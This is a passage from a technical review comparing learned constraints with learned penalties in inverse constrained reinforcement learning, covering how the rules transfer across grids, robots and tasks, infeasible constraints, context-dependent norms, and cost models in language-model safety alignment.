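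The learned values also differ greatly in size. On the published maps, the costs reach about 15, 6, 12.5 and 2.5 in the four grids, while none of the penalties appears to reach 0.6 points. The size of a cost is arbitrary under a hard rule, so the larger numbers don't mean that the constraint learner found a stricter rule. But their size would matter if a designer used them directly as penalties. In the target version of the first grid, reaching the goal earns only 2 points, so a fixed deduction of 15 for each forbidden cell would keep the agent from choosing to enter one, without a new multiplier. The experiment compares a small fixed penalty with an adjustable one, but doesn't test the large fixed penalty that Massiani and colleagues' result supports.

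### Raising only the reward

The four grids change the reward and the dynamics together. In an appendix, Yue and colleagues separate the two by raising only the goal's reward in the first grid, this time with a soft limit of 0.015 on the expected cost:

| Goal's reward in the target | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the learned penalty | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
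| With the learned constraint | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

"Safe" here means the agent stays within the limit. With a discount factor of 0.7, the limit would let the agent enter a forbidden cell two steps into the run about 3% of the time, which leaves some room for accidents. If 5% of moves are random and spread over eight directions, each step taken beside a forbidden cell has a 0.6% chance of ending in it.

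The sweep gives a rough measurement of the penalty's margin. The reward gap grows in proportion to the goal's reward, so the learned penalty must have been between 1.4 and 1.6 times the minimum. This margin is larger than in the two-column example, where a penalty of 3 was 1.2 times the minimum, but still too small for the main experiment, in which the reward at least doubled.

The sweep also largely explains the failure in the first of the four grids, since the penalty already fails at a reward of 2 without any extra random moves. The reward rose much more in the other three grids, so the increase alone was probably enough to cause failure there too, although Yue and colleagues did not vary it separately. They ran no corresponding experiment for the dynamics, where their evidence is the calculated example in which a learned cost of 0.85 lets the agent exceed a soft limit.

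The constraint's perfect record in the sweep is what the theory predicts. Yue and colleagues prove that a soft constraint remains safe when the best permitted policy and the dynamics both stay the same, and raising the goal's reward changes neither. A sweep over goal positions would have been more informative, because it would change the best permitted policy and the proof would no longer apply.

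### A cheetah with ten per cent more reward

Yue and colleagues also ran one test with continuous states and actions, using the simulated cheetah with its limit at −3. The learners could no longer query the demonstrator and had only a fixed set of recordings. The penalty came from Hugessen and colleagues' IRL-Base, and the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method.

The target environment multiplies every reward by 1.1 and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each observation. The penalty learner eliminated violations faster than the constraint learner in the source environment, but its penalty failed to prevent them in the target, where the constraint generalised better. Yue and colleagues present these results as training curves averaged over three seeds.

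If such a small increase in reward was enough to outweigh the penalty, the penalty must have exceeded the source gap by less than 10%. This is plausible, because the training objective doesn't favor a larger margin. But the penalty in the first grid still worked after a 40% increase, so a margin below 10% would be unusually small.

The noise may be the real cause. A cheetah at −2.95 can receive a reading of −3.05, and the noise also affects the readings of its joints and speeds. A network trained on clean readings may return the wrong penalty for noisy ones. The constraint's network has the same problem, but unlike the penalty, the constraint has a correction, because its multiplier can rise during training in the target until the measured cost falls.

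The increase in reward may have had no effect. Hugessen and colleagues' method relies on rescaled rewards. If the training code in the target divides rewards by their typical size, multiplying them all by 1.1 makes no difference, which leaves the noise as the only change. Testing the higher reward and the noise separately would show which explanation is right, but Yue and colleagues report only the combination.

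The cheetah test also has weaknesses unrelated to these two changes. The two learners come from different codebases, and their original versions train policies with different reinforcement-learning algorithms. If each kept its own algorithm, part of the difference in results may come from how well the algorithms handle noise. Three seeds are also few for this kind of robot, since some of Hugessen and colleagues' comparisons were inconclusive even with five.

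The cheetah test is only weak evidence that the penalty was learned close to the break-even point. The reward sweep is better evidence that learned penalties have small margins, although it covers only one grid.

### From an ant to other robots

The earlier experiments changed the robot as well as the task. In 2021, Anwar and colleagues took the rule learned from the simulated ant, which has the same limit at −3, and applied it to the same ant with two legs disabled and to a point robot that earns reward by moving counter-clockwise around a circle of radius 10.

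The point robot is a harder test of the rule than the grids are. About 40% of the circle lies behind the forbidden line, so the new task creates an incentive to cross it. To earn a high reward without violations, the robot has to behave in a way that no ant demonstrated.

The ant's constraint network, however, took 113 numbers describing the ant's state, and a point robot has no legs, so it can't supply them all. Anwar and colleagues therefore retrained the network on the ant's horizontal position alone before giving it to the point robot. This made the transfer possible, but it also meant that they had specified in advance that the rule concerned position, and the network only had to learn which positions were forbidden.

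Over five seeds, both new robots performed as well as a robot given the true rule, but only when they used the constraint learned by Anwar and colleagues' method. They did much worse with either a classifier trained to distinguish the demonstrations from an unconstrained agent's behaviour or the GAIL-based network, which had learned the rule as a penalty in the source task.

Robots using either network committed no violations but earned less than a robot that had learned no rule, even though the measured reward stops at the first violation, which cut that robot's runs short. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the two networks forbid too much.

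In the new tasks, Anwar and colleagues used all three networks as cost functions in a constrained problem with a newly fitted multiplier. The GAIL-based result is therefore not a failed transfer of a fixed penalty, though it resembles one. That network caused no violations but prevented the robots from doing their tasks, whereas a penalty that has become too small causes violations. The experiment is evidence about how to train the network, since two networks that worked equally well in the source task had learned very different things.

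### The same transfers with other learners

In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues repeated both transfer experiments with ten seeds and a new method that also handles stochastic dynamics.

In the source environment, the new method trains a policy to maximise

$$r(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \phi(s,a),$$

where $\phi$ is a list of non-negative features computed by a neural network and $\lambda$ is a list of non-negative weights. The method learns both from the demonstrations and has no other multiplier. The product $\lambda \cdot \phi$ is therefore a learned penalty of the merged kind that Hugessen and colleagues later described. For the new robots, Baert and colleagues treated the product as a cost function and used a training algorithm that fits a new multiplier.

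On both robots, the transferred rule worked slightly better than the one from Anwar and colleagues' method. This supports Hugessen and colleagues' expectation that a designer can learn the product of cost and multiplier and still reuse it as a constraint. Baert and colleagues did not try the product as a fixed penalty on the new robots, so the result doesn't show that the new multiplier was necessary.

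They also transferred rules from a GAIL-based learner and from Liu, Luo and colleagues' variational method. Both led to far less reward and far more violations than the new method. The GAIL-based network had prevented every violation in Anwar and colleagues' version of the test by being too strict, but here the same design allowed too many. Because the direction of the failure depended on who built the learner, it is weak evidence against the whole class of methods.

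The variational method learns an explicit constraint, so its failure is more informative. All the methods had performed about equally well on the original ant, so performance there did not predict performance on the new robots. Storing the rule as a constraint and refitting the multiplier didn't help when the learned cost function was wrong.

### Six thousand trays

Jang and colleagues varied the situations a single robot worked in. In the main simulation, the tray-carrying robot learned its tilt limit from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. It then had to carry three types of object, two of them new, in 6,000 test environments. Half of these environments had starts and goals similar to those in the demonstrations, and half had random ones.

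Two smaller tests used 32 demonstrations each and 100 new environments each. In one, the robot followed a curved wall at a distance between 0.10 and 0.15. In the other, it wiped a curved surface while pressing with a force of at least 0.8. (The paper's introduction gives 6,000 as the total for all three tasks, but the description of the experiments gives 6,000 for the tray alone.)

A new object changes the dynamics because it tips differently. A new goal changes the task reward, though the reward is always for getting closer to the goal. The rules here concern angles, distances to a moving reference point, and forces, unlike those in the other experiments.

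Jang and colleagues' method, which splits a learned reward into a task part and a remainder, completed up to 89.1% of the tray tasks. With the new objects, it outperformed the next best method, from Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72%. Anwar and colleagues' method and two other constraint learners performed similarly to one another when the starts and goals resembled those in the demonstrations, but their success rates dropped sharply with unfamiliar objects.

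Jang and colleagues suspected that the rules learned by rival methods included parts of the old task. They tested this in 100 simple reaching environments by comparing each learned rule with the true task reward at 1,000 sampled points. The correlation was close to zero for their own method but high for the others, so those rules still rewarded or punished progress on the original task. This was true even of the rival constraint learners, which were given the task reward from the start.

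The results for constraints are less favourable in the tray test than in the grids. Anwar and colleagues' method, which learns an explicit constraint, does well when the constraint is transferred from one ant to another, but much less well when the object on the tray changes. A learned constraint is independent of the task only if the learning method keeps task-specific information out of it.

Two of the five competing approaches used imitation methods that learn something close to a penalty, and they had the lowest success rates on the tray task. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the approaches prohibiting too much, as Anwar and colleagues did. In the wall and wiping tasks, the competing GAIL-based approach often reached the goal but broke the rule on the way. No comparison used the learned remainder as a fixed penalty in the new environments. Jang and colleagues applied it with a new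 multiplier, much as Baert and colleagues did with their product.

The large number of tests makes the success rates precise for these 32 demonstrations, but it doesn't show how much the rates would vary with another set of the same size.

Jang and colleagues also tried their method on a physical robot arm, which learned to carry a bar-shaped object and then carried a T-shaped one without large tilts, but they did not measure a success rate. The experiment also illustrates a practical difficulty of training in the real world. Whenever the object tipped by more than 90 degrees or left the workspace, a motorised mechanism had to put it back, which took up to 17 seconds. Such a mechanism works for plastic objects, but it cannot undo the effects of every rule a robot might break during training.

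### A penalty meant to move between maps

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) presents learning penalties as a way to transfer rules between environments, although some other researchers regard penalties as tied to one environment. Its "soft constraints" are penalties for each violation, not limits on average cost. The method starts from the known task reward and uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the penalties that best explain the demonstrations.

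The penalties depend on features, such as the colour of a cell, so a penalty for entering green cells applies on any map that has them. A list of forbidden locations doesn't carry over in this way, even as a hard constraint. When only the layout changes, the choice of features can therefore matter more than the choice between a penalty and a constraint.

The point values in their grids also favour penalties. A straight move loses 4 points, a diagonal move loses about 5.7, and breaking a rule loses 50, while reaching the goal earns 10. Without discounting, a route through one forbidden cell is worthwhile only if it saves more than 12 straight moves. Few layout changes on a small grid would create such a shortcut, so a learner that recovers a penalty anywhere near 50 can reuse it on many maps. This would change if ten times as many points were deducted for every move, because saving two straight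 moves would then outweigh the penalty.

In this setting, the rule itself is a penalty, so a strict ban would be wrong. In Yue and colleagues' grids, by contrast, no reward justifies a violation. Both papers can therefore be right about the rules they study.

Glazier and colleagues also describe how to convert penalties into probabilities. They compare each penalty with the spread of the learned rewards, and treat a relatively large penalty as more likely to reflect a real rule. One reason they give for the conversion is that it allows comparison between environments with different reward scales. Multiplying all rewards and penalties by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged, whereas a fixed penalty can become useless when the rewards are rescaled. But the conversion keeps only the judgment that something is forbidden and discards the size of the penalty. A designer who used the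 probabilities to rule out actions would have turned the penalty into a constraint.

### The comparison that is missing

The experiments combine two choices that a designer can make separately. One is whether the learner estimates a cost and multiplier as one product or keeps them apart. The other is whether the designer keeps the size of the penalty fixed after the move or fits a new multiplier:

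| How the learner represented the rule in the source | Fixed size in the target | New multiplier in the target |
|---|---|---|
| One product or total reward | Unsafe in the tests by Yue and colleagues | Worked for Baert and colleagues and Jang and colleagues, but not for the GAIL-based learners |
| Separate cost function | No test in these studies | Worked for Yue and colleagues and Anwar and colleagues, but not for the variational method |

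Penalties fail most clearly in the first column, where the size stays fixed. In the second column, both ways of learning sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. This pattern suggests that fixing the size causes the violations, and that learning a single product does no harm in itself. The evidence is not conclusive, because the entries come from different robots, rules and implementations.

A direct test would use one learned cost function in the target task with three agents. The first would keep the multiplier from the source task, the second would use ten times that multiplier, and the third would fit a new one. Since the agents would share the same cost function, any difference between them would come from the multiplier. The second agent matters most because its approach is easy and a practical designer would try it first. If it did as well as the third agent on a realistic range of tasks,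 there would be much less need to refit the multiplier.

The test would also have to change one thing at a time. It could raise only the reward, then change only the dynamics, then move only the goal. Moving the goal is the change most like a new task, and Yue and colleagues' experiments don't include it. The test should also include an agent that only imitates the demonstrator, to show whether the new tasks require a learned rule.

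Evaluations should count violations during training separately, because a large fixed penalty discourages them from the start, while a multiplier that is still being fitted may not. Measuring only the final policies, or the average violation rate late in training, would miss that advantage.

The 2026 studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues don't fill this gap. So far, the experimental evidence against fixed penalties consists of tests on four grids, one reward sweep and one simulated cheetah, all from the same paper.

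## When a strict prohibition should not carry over unchanged

A hard constraint stays in force no matter how much reward an agent could gain by breaking it in a new task. People usually choose hard constraints for this reason, but in some new environments it is a drawback.

### When every option risks a violation

Suppose a delivery robot has stopped on a level crossing and must get off before a train arrives. Both ways off are icy. One earns 9 points of task reward with a 1% risk of sliding into a forbidden cell, and the other earns 10 points with a 10% risk.

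A hard constraint requires an expected cost of zero, which neither route has. The constrained problem therefore has no solution, and a 1% risk fails the test just as a 10% risk does. A penalty of $p$ for entering the cell gives each route a value:

$$\text{safer route: } 9 - 0.01p, \qquad \text{riskier route: } 10 - 0.1p$$

With a penalty of 20, the safer route scores 8.8 and the riskier one 8. With a penalty of 3, the riskier route scores higher, at 9.7 to 8.97. A learned penalty will therefore always rank the options, but it may rank them badly. If the demonstrator once gave up a single point to avoid certain entry, any penalty above 1 is consistent with that choice. Here the penalty must exceed 11.1 for the safer route to score higher, because the choice of route changes the risk by only nine percentage points.

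Much of the theory of hard constraints excludes cases where no safe option exists. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) assumes that every state has at least one safe action. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) bases its safety guarantee on a known policy that stays strictly within the limits, and argues that real applications commonly have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. Doing nothing is safe for most kitchen robots, but a robot that stays still on a level crossing could be hit by a train.

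Sometimes the designer is to blame for the lack of a safe option. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two causes, a badly solved policy and a badly designed constraint. Its example is a car whose constraint covers only the next step, so the car can satisfy it until a violation is unavoidable. A constraint that covers more steps would prevent this without the need for a penalty.

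On the icy crossing, the usual training algorithm would still return a policy. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves that if no policy can meet the limit from some state, the multiplier for that state keeps rising towards infinity. Once the multiplier passes 11.1, the robot takes the safer route, but earlier training rounds can still affect the result. If entering the cell costs 1 and each round adds the expected cost to the multiplier, the robot takes the riskier route for the first 112 rounds. Mixing the policies from 1,000 rounds equally, as Kim and colleagues do, then gives an overall risk of about 2%, twice the lowest possible.

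A designer could instead replace the limit of zero with a small positive one. *Recovery RL* (2020) limits the probability of ever violating the constraint during a run, which suits this example. A limit of 0.5% again leaves no solution. A limit of 5% rules out always taking the riskier route, though a robot allowed to randomise can still take it 44% of the time. With a limit of 10%, the robot always takes the riskier route for the extra point. A demonstrator who never broke the rule gives no evidence for any of these limits, so the designer has to choose one, ideally knowing the lowest risk achievable in the target.

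Another response is to minimise violations wherever compliance is impossible. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) takes this approach. From states where the constraint can hold throughout, the agent maximises reward subject to it. From all other states, it minimises the size of future violations. An agent that minimised the probability of a violation instead would choose the 1% route without a penalty of the right size.

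This rule provides an answer again, but it ignores the task reward in the situations where a trade-off might be sensible. If the other route had a risk of 1.1% and were worth 1,000 points, perhaps because it saved the cargo, the rule would still select the 9-point route. The designer must also decide how to measure a violation. The 2026 method scores a run by its worst moment, so it ranks a car that drifts 30 cm over a line for a minute above one that drifts 40 cm over for a second. Adding up the violation over time would reverse that ranking.

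With several rules, the designer also needs to compare different kinds of violation. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, study hard constraints that cannot all be met at once, which can make training unstable. Their method moves the policy towards the solution of the closest problem whose constraints can all be met. They illustrate it with a toy driving task that limits total acceleration and protects pedestrians. Such limits can conflict. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s may brake at no more than 3 m/s², and a pedestrian steps out 40 m ahead. The car has to brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time, and most people would want it to break the acceleration limit.

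Demonstrations that never violate a constraint don't show which violation is worse. Suppose a demonstrator gives up five points of reward to avoid scratching a table and one point to avoid breaking a vase, because those happened to be the detours required. The smallest penalties that explain this are just over five for the table and just over one for the vase. A robot using those penalties that later has to damage one of them would break the vase, even if that is worse. A learned hard constraint doesn't rank the two violations either, because any positive weights on them explain the same behaviour. To learn which is worse, the robot would need to see someone choose between them.

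The penalty therefore has a limited advantage in these cases. It provides a ranking automatically, but a designer can also get one from a constraint by adding a fallback rule. Either ranking is only as good as the information about how bad each violation is.

### Rules with missing conditions

Liu and colleagues use the distance between cars on a motorway to show that a rule can depend on circumstances. A short gap is safe when cars merge slowly in heavy traffic and good weather, but the gap needs to be longer in bad weather when traffic is fast and sparse. They warn that a fixed minimum distance learned from recordings could be too strict in some conditions and dangerously lax in others.

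The motorway benchmark in the same survey nevertheless uses a fixed distance of 20 m, along with a speed limit of 40 m/s. A car covers 20 m in half a second at that speed, but takes four seconds in a queue moving at 5 m/s.

Suppose drivers keep at least 20 m apart in slow, dry traffic and 80 m apart in fast, wet traffic, and a robot learns a hard constraint from these distances alone. If the recordings come from dry days, the robot will follow far too closely in the rain. If they come from wet days, it may be unable to merge into a slow queue. If they come from both, the learned minimum still can't be more than 20 m, because a hard constraint has to permit everything the demonstrators did, so the robot will apply the dry-weather rule in all conditions.

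A learned penalty has no advantage over a learned constraint when weather is missing from the learner's inputs, because neither can then depend on it. Adding weather and speed to the features helps only if the demonstrations cover enough combinations. If all the demonstrations come from dry roads, a learner that detects rain still has to extrapolate.

A robot whose rule is never to hit the car in front can work out the right distance on a wet road, as in the braking example, but it can't work out that the speed limit is lower outside a school at certain hours, because that condition is part of the rule. Liu and colleagues suggest using networks that process sequences to learn constraints that change, and updating the constraints as new observations arrive.

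Other rules depend on what has already happened. *ILCL* (2025) learns logical constraints of this kind from demonstrations, then trains policies under them in new, randomly generated environments. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a care robot that should help a patient only if the patient's most recent signal gave consent. Because the patient signals only occasionally, the robot has to remember the last signal.

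Kasenberg and colleagues simulated 500 trials, each with 30 demonstrations of 30 steps, and trained a robot by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In every trial, the robot took the wrong action in 30% to 70% of steps. They attribute this to the robot's lack of memory, since a standard reward depends only on the present situation and the latest action.

That explanation doesn't fit the experiment. The simulated state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so a robot with no other memory can obey the rule by following any signal and otherwise repeating its last action. The learner couldn't find this policy because its reward was built from one feature per state, with none for actions. The patient's signals arrive at random whatever the robot does, so under such a reward the same action is best in every state. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong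 about half the time, which matches the results.

Memory still matters, because no reward or cost function based on the current state and action could express the rule if the state didn't record the previous action. Kasenberg and colleagues propose learning the rule as a formula in temporal logic, which can refer to earlier events, and expanding the state to store whatever the formula needs. They argue against relying on the designer to add the missing information to the state, because knowing what to add is almost the same as knowing the rule. They did not run their method on the consent task, and acknowledge that finding such a complex formula would take a long time.

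### Limits that belong to the demonstrator

A person steering a robot arm with a joystick may be able to move it along only one axis at a time. The robot can move along all of them at once, so it doesn't need to copy this limit. *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns the goal from such demonstrations but not the restrictions on how to reach it.

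LfCD-GRIP first trains a network to estimate how close each state is to the goal. A demonstrated state $k$ steps before the end gets the value $\delta^k$, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. The robot's reward for a move is how much the move increases this value. Because the reward depends only on states, the robot can use actions that the demonstrator didn't have.

An earlier version of this idea trained the network to assign a value of zero to the states the robot visited during its own exploration, which discouraged shortcuts. LfCD-GRIP instead looks for two states on the robot's path where the network is confident and fills in the values between them. It measures confidence by running the network several times with random parts switched off and checking how much the outputs vary.

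For example, let $\delta = 0.95$, and suppose the robot finds a four-move shortcut from a state 20 demonstrated steps before the goal to a state 4 steps before it. These states have values of 0.36 and 0.81. The state halfway along the shortcut gets a value of $0.95^{12}$, or 0.54, although no demonstrator went there.

In a simulated maze, Li and colleagues limited the demonstrators to a tenth of the robot's full acceleration. LfCD-GRIP reached the goal in every run and averaged 100 steps, compared with 113 for the earlier version. All its actions exceeded the demonstrators' limit. GAIL succeeded in 69% of runs, and a method that copied the demonstrators' actions succeeded in 12%. LfCD-GRIP also finished fastest in two simulated arm tasks with restricted demonstrators. These comparisons used four random seeds. On a physical arm, with demonstrations from a joystick that controlled one axis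 at a time, LfCD-GRIP picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds. The copying method took 100 seconds, about eight times as long, although Li and colleagues describe LfCD-GRIP as ten times faster.

In another of their tests, a limit on how the demonstrator can move could easily be mistaken for a prohibition. The demonstrator crosses a grid from corner to corner along the top and right edges, moving only up, down, left and right. The robot can also move diagonally, but only LfCD-GRIP discovered the diagonal shortcut. On a five-by-five grid, the demonstrator's route would take eight moves and the diagonal four. A constraint learner that assumed the demonstrator could move diagonally would infer from the longer route that something on the diagonal is forbidden, whereas LfCD-GRIP treats those cells as free.

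The constraint learner can avoid this mistake if it is given the moves available to the demonstrator. Without diagonal moves, no route takes fewer than eight steps, so going along the edges is not a detour and provides no evidence of a ban.

LfCD-GRIP has the opposite problem, because it ignores every limit on the demonstrator's actions, whatever the reason. Li and colleagues list hardware safety among the reasons for restricting demonstrators. If someone moves an arm slowly because a colleague is standing next to it, a robot trained this way would learn to move as fast as it can. The method would reward a shortcut through a forbidden cell as much as one through a free cell.

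Storing rules separately is useful here. A designer who has one constraint for the joystick's limits and another for the distance to people can easily delete the first and keep the second. This is harder if a single network, whether it represents a cost or a penalty, has learned both.

### Absolute rules and rules that yield

Glazier and colleagues ask whether we always obey traffic rules or exceed the speed limit in an emergency. They treat constraints that come from morals and social norms as graded, with penalties proportional to the seriousness of each violation. However, their experiments don't test differences in seriousness, because every forbidden state, action and feature in the generated grids carries the same penalty.

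An absolute prohibition holds whatever is at stake, while a threshold prohibition gives way once the stakes are high enough. A fixed penalty expresses a threshold, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of stakes. Suppose speeding would earn a driver 5 points for delivering a parcel early, or 1,000 points for getting a dying patient to hospital in time:

| How the robot stores the rule | Parcel, 5 points | Parcel with a bonus, 200 points | Patient, 1,000 points |
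|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| Penalty of 100 | Obeys | Speeds | Speeds |
| Hard constraint with an exception for emergencies | Obeys | Obeys | Speeds |

Under the penalty, the robot responds correctly to the emergency even if nobody foresaw it, but a client can also buy permission to speed. The exception handles the emergency without allowing this, as long as the designer foresaw the emergency and the robot can recognise one. If the demonstrators delivered only ordinary parcels, their behaviour fits all three rows.

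Penalties have another advantage once the stakes exceed the threshold. A robot that loses 100 points for each violation still avoids unnecessary ones on the way to hospital. If the exception suspends the rule entirely, nothing discourages the robot from speeding where it saves no time.

Listing exceptions is also difficult. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm. Neither a penalty nor a constraint solves this, because a person must still decide, or a learner must infer, what counts as a violation.

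An agent can violate an explicit norm to a greater or lesser degree. Kasenberg and colleagues measure how badly a sequence of events breaks a norm by counting the fewest time steps that one would have to delete for the rest to comply, with later steps weighted less. A robot can use this measure to choose between violations without any task reward. The measure is crude because it counts time steps, which makes an hour of illegal parking worse than a single punch.

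In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) study how people infer norms. They suggest that people think of norms as constraints shared by everyone in a situation, and of desires as personal. They asked 200 people in the United States about two scenarios, one involving returning a tray in a restaurant and the other littering. In each, an actor could follow or break a possible norm, and an onlooker could then object or say nothing.

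Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after the actor broke it, but more likely again if the onlooker objected. This differs from Scobee and Sastry's method, in which one violation permanently rules out a constraint. Recordings of a lone demonstrator also never contain evidence like the onlooker's objection.

The results don't support a complete separation between norms and desires. Participants thought people would be more likely to want to return a tray if there was a norm to do so. Tan and Ong therefore prefer a model in which norms affect behaviour both directly and by changing what people want. Averaged over the scenarios, its predictions correlated with participants' judgments at 0.939, compared with 0.931 for a model in which desires don't depend on norms. This difference is too small to decide between them. In the tray scenario, which Tan and Ong call hard to interpret,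 a model without norms did as well as the preferred one.

If norms do change what people want, the reward a robot infers from them may already include part of a moral rule. A designer who then replaces that reward for a new task would discard that part and keep only what the robot had stored as a constraint. However, the study examined how people explain behaviour and did not test whether either kind of rule transfers to a new task.

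### Language models

A language model can also have a separate cost model. Liu and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues (2024), who learned a cost model from people's preferences and used a Lagrange method to align language models with safety requirements. Liu and colleagues propose inferring the constraints directly from observed data instead, and list this as an open question. In that discussion, they cite no test of whether a separate cost model carries over to new tasks better than a single reward model does. A direct test would train both kinds of system on the same judgments of helpfulness and harm, then change what counts as helpful. The system with the cost model would keep it and fit a new multiplier, while the other would add the new task reward to its old combined score.
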